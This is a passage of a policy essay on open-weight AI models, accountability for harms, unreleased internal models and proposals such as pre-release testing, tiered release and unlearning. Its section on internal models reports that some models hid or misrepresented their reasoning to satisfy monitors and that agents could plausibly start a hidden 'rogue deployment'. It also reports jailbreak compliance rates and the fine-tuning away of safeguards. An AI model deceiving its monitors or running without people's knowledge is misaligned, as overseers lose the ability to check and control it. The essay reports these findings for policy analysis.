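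The work that clinics need in common doesn't grow this way. Suppose one clinic discovers that the model recommends the wrong doses for children. It can fix its own copy, but it doesn't know which other clinics have the model, and it may not be able to find out who introduced the fault. A company that ran the model as a service could correct it for all of them at once. So accountability lags in open ecosystems too, mainly in tracing faults, warning other users and checking what modifiers upload, and less in organisations' checks on their own use of a model.

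### Whether diffusion still decides who leads

Research that accelerates itself strengthens critics' objection to Ding's theory of slow diffusion, because a laboratory can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to two, a four-month lag would mean a gap of four times instead of about 2.2, by the earlier formula for converting a lag into a ratio.

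The lag could also grow. Suppose the leader starts making two years' worth of progress each year, while a follower four months behind continues at the old pace. After a year, the follower is behind by 16 months of progress at the old pace. The leader now covers that distance in eight months, so the lag has doubled and the gap in capability has quadrupled.

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail the best models rose only from three months to four. The lag may have grown so little because followers used AI to speed up their own research or learned from the leaders' released models. But the estimate covers only public models, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any public one. Followers can't distill a model they can't use, so keeping the best models internal could lengthen the lag.

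The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think faster research would matter less than this suggests. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), partly in response to AI 2027, a forecast of rapid progress to superintelligence. In *AI Policy and the Legal System*, Curl summarises them as arguing that AI's effects on society depend on diffusion, not invention, and that the outside world limits how good AI can become at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion. They put electricity in the same category, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the idea to law, where a model that drafts well won't necessarily lower what clients pay.

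Both sides could be right, since Anthropic might double the pace of its research again while most hospitals take ten years to reorganise around AI. The dispute is about whether a laboratory or government could turn a large lead into power before the rest of the economy had adopted the technology. Cotra thinks it might, and expects that AI that emerged from such a feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons. Mother Jones notes that sceptics attribute recent gains partly to huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue.

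Ding's argument still largely holds for income and growth despite faster research, because a better model doesn't raise a factory's output until the factory uses it. The argument is weaker for military power than it was a year ago. It would be weaker still if other laboratories found what METR found at Anthropic, but OpenAI's results so far don't match.

### Models that outsiders never see

Outsiders can try a model once it is released, whether openly or as a paid service. Developers also use unreleased models, which may now be much stronger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. According to the article, some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or misrepresented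 it to satisfy the people monitoring them, and one unreleased Claude model helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Many employees no longer believed their companies could release such models safely, and people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. That would prevent customers from misusing the models, but the models could still cause harm, as OpenAI's internal prototype did at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

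AI companies receive some outside scrutiny. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without people's knowledge. But companies decide whether to give METR access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

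Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. The reason is plausible, but such secrecy conflicts with outside checking, because the details that would let outsiders check the speed-up might also help rivals reproduce it. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that one of the assessment's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw.

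Anthropic has also set its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", at which it plans stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic holds most of the evidence and decides when it has met the threshold. In August the company said that it hadn't. In the filing for its stock market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that it already has.

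Public authorities have stronger powers. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks to investors, and Congress could subpoena the full assessment, as Zvi urges. The June export controls even applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. But investigations take time. METR's assessment alone lasted 11 weeks, and at METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 60% in that time.

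Konwinski calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can work on the best models only if a few companies let them. He thinks this makes AI less safe, because fields such as medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Outside researchers can study open models, but a fault that appears only in a stronger internal model can stay hidden until the developer reports it or the model harms someone.

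## Proposals to keep models open and someone answerable

Most reform proposals try to keep capable models open while making someone answer for what those models do. The proposals can be compared by asking whether AI would still spread as widely, whether the best developers would keep their lead, whether investigators would find it easier to trace a harm, and whether anyone would stand to lose something if a model caused harm.

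### Testing before release

Dario Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. His proposal, in the July post that Anthropic published, would exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from startups and universities. The tests would then show whether open models are more dangerous, so lawmakers wouldn't have to decide that in advance.

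An open model needs a harder test than a closed one, because people will alter it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop held with GitHub, suggests that testers could fine-tune a model to behave as badly as possible. Suppose two developers have identical models that could help someone attack a power grid. The developer that keeps its model closed may pass by showing that its filters catch such requests. The one that releases its model openly has to show that the model is safe without filters, because users can leave them out.

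Critics call mandatory testing regulatory capture, because only large laboratories can easily afford to comply. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Amodei's exemption the right answer to this charge in principle, but adds that AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone. The exemption also wouldn't help a small company that builds a very capable model.

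The closest bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

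Another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, fits closed services much better than open models. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. But the bill might not apply to open models at all. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away may earn much less than that, even if millions of people use the model.

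### Release in tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose in *Beyond the Binary* that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and test methods. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data only with approved researchers. Other people could use it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights.

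Each company now decides for itself whether to release its models' weights. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure help with weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous as Opus 4, but no common standard required anyone to test whether it was.

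Vetted access would make tracing easier because the developer would know who had a copy. The developer could also put a different mark in each copy to show who leaked it, though a skilled person might remove the mark. A researcher who leaked a model could lose access to future ones, but the leaked copy would be as hard to recall as any other.

Vetting favours people at established institutions, and a startup without credentials might wait a long time for approval. Özcan and colleagues reply that most models would stay open and that others could later move into freer tiers as safeguards improve. They accept that some future models may never be safe to open. People could still use such models through paid services, but organisations that must run their own copy could not.

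### Brooks's case against precaution

The policy writer Ben Brooks thinks precautionary rules put open developers at an unfair disadvantage. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he points out that a closed developer controls who uses its model, so it can comply fairly easily with export controls, licensing or a vague duty to prevent misuse. An open developer lacks this control and may not know what the law requires of it. Exempting smaller models only postpones the problem, because a developer that keeps improving its model eventually crosses the threshold and faces all the uncertainty at once. Courts would also judge it by customs that come mostly from closed companies.

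Brooks would therefore allow powerful open models by default. He thinks governments should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce at a lower cost, and that they should weigh proven risks against the benefits they would give up. They should also consider how confident anyone can be in a risk estimate. Suppose two experts both put the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster at 1%, but one has run repeated trials, while the other is guessing and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 5%. By Brooks's standard, the guess is a much weaker reason to restrict the model.

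Brooks also objects to treating the model's own safeguards as the main defence. Someone who wants to make a weapon still needs materials, and companies that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can refuse an order. Banks can block payments, and security firms can fix the flaws that attackers would use. If developers keep their best models closed, he expects "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a few companies and can't properly inspect or change them.

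Brooks is right that vague liability is harder on open developers than on closed ones. His complaint is weaker against a test for dangerous capabilities, because he accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one. If open models fail such a test more often, the test may be measuring a real difference in risk.

Some of his evidence is also out of date. In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee described attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees also reported an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as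 Mythos Preview, a closed model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The Korean attacker may not have needed an open model, since other hackers have used closed ones, and the American developer competes with Z.ai, but the advantage to attackers no longer looks negligible.

Özcan and colleagues think waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released. If a regulator holds back a harmless model for three months, the public loses only three months of its benefits. Brooks could answer that if regulators held back every model for three months, open developers would always be three months behind.

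Testing offers a solution because it produces the evidence Brooks asks for. If necessary, he would accept a rule requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document why they decided to publish. Those documents could later help a court establish what a developer knew. Brooks and Amodei therefore agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. When test results are unclear, Brooks would let the developer publish. Amodei doesn't say in his post what he would do.

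### Open versions on a schedule

Antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability so that they can work together against security threats such as theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute would offer this protection only to laboratories that promise to publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. A laboratory that broke its promise would presumably lose the protection.

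The institute argues that American open releases are too irregular for businesses to plan around. Regular releases would help American models spread, and hosts would compete to offer them cheaply. Cooperation against distillation might also protect the laboratories' lead, though publishing their models would reduce that lead somewhat.

Choosing when to publish would be difficult. In 2026 government testers found the best Chinese open models roughly four to eight months behind the best American closed ones. If an American laboratory published each model a year after launch, developers could already download something better from China. If it published after four months, the open version could compete, but outside hosts could undercut the laboratory's own service while the model was still fairly new. The institute concedes that few models may be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish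 and old enough not to threaten the laboratory's business.

An American model might win some customers on security even if it were slightly less capable. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Openness alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's weaknesses, because OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as every DeepSeek model. This resistance is valuable to a bank that runs a chatbot, but it is much less of an obstacle to a criminal, who can fine-tune the safeguards away.

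### Duties for repositories, hosts and product builders

Partnership on AI would spread responsibility among everyone who handles a model. It gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent:

- The developer can screen such material out of the training data.
- Developers and modifiers can add filters.
- Hosts can remove models designed to make these images.
- App builders can detect the images and let users report them.

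Dries Buytaert's principle that responsibility follows control leads to a similar division.

These measures would help more with tracing than pre-release testing would, because most of the missing information is about the people who modify models. If Hugging Face had to verify uploaders' identities privately and check the parent models they declared, the cleaning app's customer would have a much better chance of finding the stranger who removed the safety warnings. Hugging Face already uses a commercial scanner called Guardian, which has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models. But it looks for threats such as hidden backdoors, so it might not detect that a model had stopped warning people about toxic gas.

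Identity checks could drive away volunteers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and people who want to cause harm could upload their models somewhere else. But the checks could work on careless people like the stranger in the cleaning app example, who had no reason to avoid a well-known site. Partnership on AI distinguishes such reckless use from deliberate misuse, for which it recommends wider public protections, including controls on materials for biological weapons.

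The duties could also depend on an organization's size and what it does. A government could require a company that runs a model for paying customers to keep logs without imposing that duty on every volunteer-run repository.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which he thinks may make open models safer. Such methods generally aim to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove before release. The developer could then publish the model without that part and keep a full version for vetted biologists.

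The post gives no measurements. It would be especially useful to know how much dangerous knowledge remains after the removal, how much useful ability disappears with it, and how much it would cost to train the knowledge back in. If retraining cost a few hundred dollars, the method would mainly prevent accidents, but if it cost nearly as much as training a new model, the method could make some otherwise unsafe releases safe.

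Other methods have the same aim. A developer can filter the training data, as Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks for K3.1 Pro, or use machine unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Tampering Attack Resistance trains a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. Deep-Lock encrypts the weights so that only someone with a key can modify them. Özcan and colleagues consider unlearning, Tampering Attack Resistance and Deep-Lock early-stage, and say nobody yet knows whether unlearning can withstand determined retraining. They also cite research showing that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

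Separation is probably easier for some dangers than others. A model can be useful to most people even if it can't explain how to make a virus more infectious. It is harder to build a good programming model that can't find security flaws, because programmers need to find them too. A successful method wouldn't by itself make anyone answerable, but a regulator could require developers to use it and penalise those that didn't.

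### Public support for American open models

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill by Republican congressman Gabe Evans, would promote American open models without restricting anyone. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would identify obstacles to the use of American open models and work with companies to remove them. It would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, data leaks and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American models.

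Evans introduced the bill on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), and the subcommittee approved it five days later. It still needs approval from the full committee, both chambers and the president. In *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected that the bill applies a double standard, because officials would publicise the risks of foreign models while promoting American ones. The criticism is fair, even though the newspaper has an obvious interest in making it. A model that gives dangerous advice is no safer because its developer is American, and the department could answer the objection by running the same tests on American and foreign models.

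Hedlin proposes much larger support through an advance market commitment. The government would set performance and safety standards, then promise to pay any American developer that published a model meeting them. If it offered $2 billion for a model that cost $1 billion to train, a laboratory could use the promise to raise money from investors, and taxpayers would pay nothing if the laboratory failed. Hedlin thinks the whole programme would need tens of billions of dollars. He also wants agencies to favour secure American open models when they need to run or adapt AI themselves.

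Payment would help developers recover the training costs that outside hosts don't share. It could also create mild accountability if the government paid only developers that documented their tests and training data. But a developer could lose only the payment, and the arrangement would not compensate injured people.

The table applies the four questions to each proposal, on the assumption that the law can reach the developer.

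| Proposal | Spread of AI | Frontier lead | Tracing | Who could lose something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Little change for models below the threshold | Short delay for the leaders | A record of what the developer knew | The developer, if a regulator can block a release |
| Release in tiers | Slower for the strongest models | Better protected from copying | Known recipients | Recipients who break the rules |
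| Scheduled open versions | Faster, if the versions are competitive | Help against distillation, but rivals get the open versions | Little change | Laboratories that miss the schedule |
| Duties for repositories, hosts and builders | Some added cost | Little change | Better records of modifiers | Hosts, builders and identified modifiers |
| Separable training | Safer models could stay open | Some abilities stay private | No change | Nobody, unless a law requires it |
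| Public support | Faster for American models | Mostly helps the supplier lead | Better only if payment requires records | Developers that fail to qualify |

### Models from abroad

None of these proposals would bind developers abroad. An American law can require Meta to test a model, but if Moonshot publishes an untested one in Beijing, anyone in Ohio can download it. A strict domestic rule might even increase the use of foreign models by delaying American ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Mishcon de Reya thinks computing power is the only realistic one, because chips are scarce and traceable while anyone can copy software. Chip controls can slow the next foreign model but don't affect those already released.

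Governments can also put pressure on businesses that use foreign models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the two House committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that they want to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The committees compare the models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They think AI models could be harder to remove because companies rename them and build them into other products.

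The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a milder measure the administration has considered, which would make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Officials meant it to discourage companies from using these models, but it would also help an injured customer trace which model was involved. It would help more if companies had to name every model they used, including American ones. Cursor has already told Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

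Amodei pointed out that restricting businesses would do little about deliberate misuse, but businesses also cause harm through carelessness. A government could reduce that harm by letting hosts and businesses offer only models that had passed its tests, wherever the models came from. Testers could download the weights themselves. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would have a reason to prepare for the tests. The rule would not cover someone running a model privately.

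Only an agreement that included China could require tests before Chinese developers published their models. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too. Hedlin adds that the United States would be more credible if it had frontier open models of its own. If it proposed safety rules for open models while all the strongest ones were Chinese, Beijing might see the proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. He also suggests sharing methods for making open models safer, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

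Compliance would be easier to check for open models than for secret military ones, because each country could download and test what the other's developers published. But by the time a test revealed a violation, it would be too late to withdraw the model. Beijing may also restrict its developers for its own reasons. The House committees say it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would reduce the supply of untested weights but also cut off countries that have come to rely on Chinese releases. An agreement between the two governments would cover most of today's strongest open models, but not those of Mistral in France, which is committed to open weights. As training gets cheaper, developers in more countries will also be able to build models as dangerous as the ones the agreement was meant to control.
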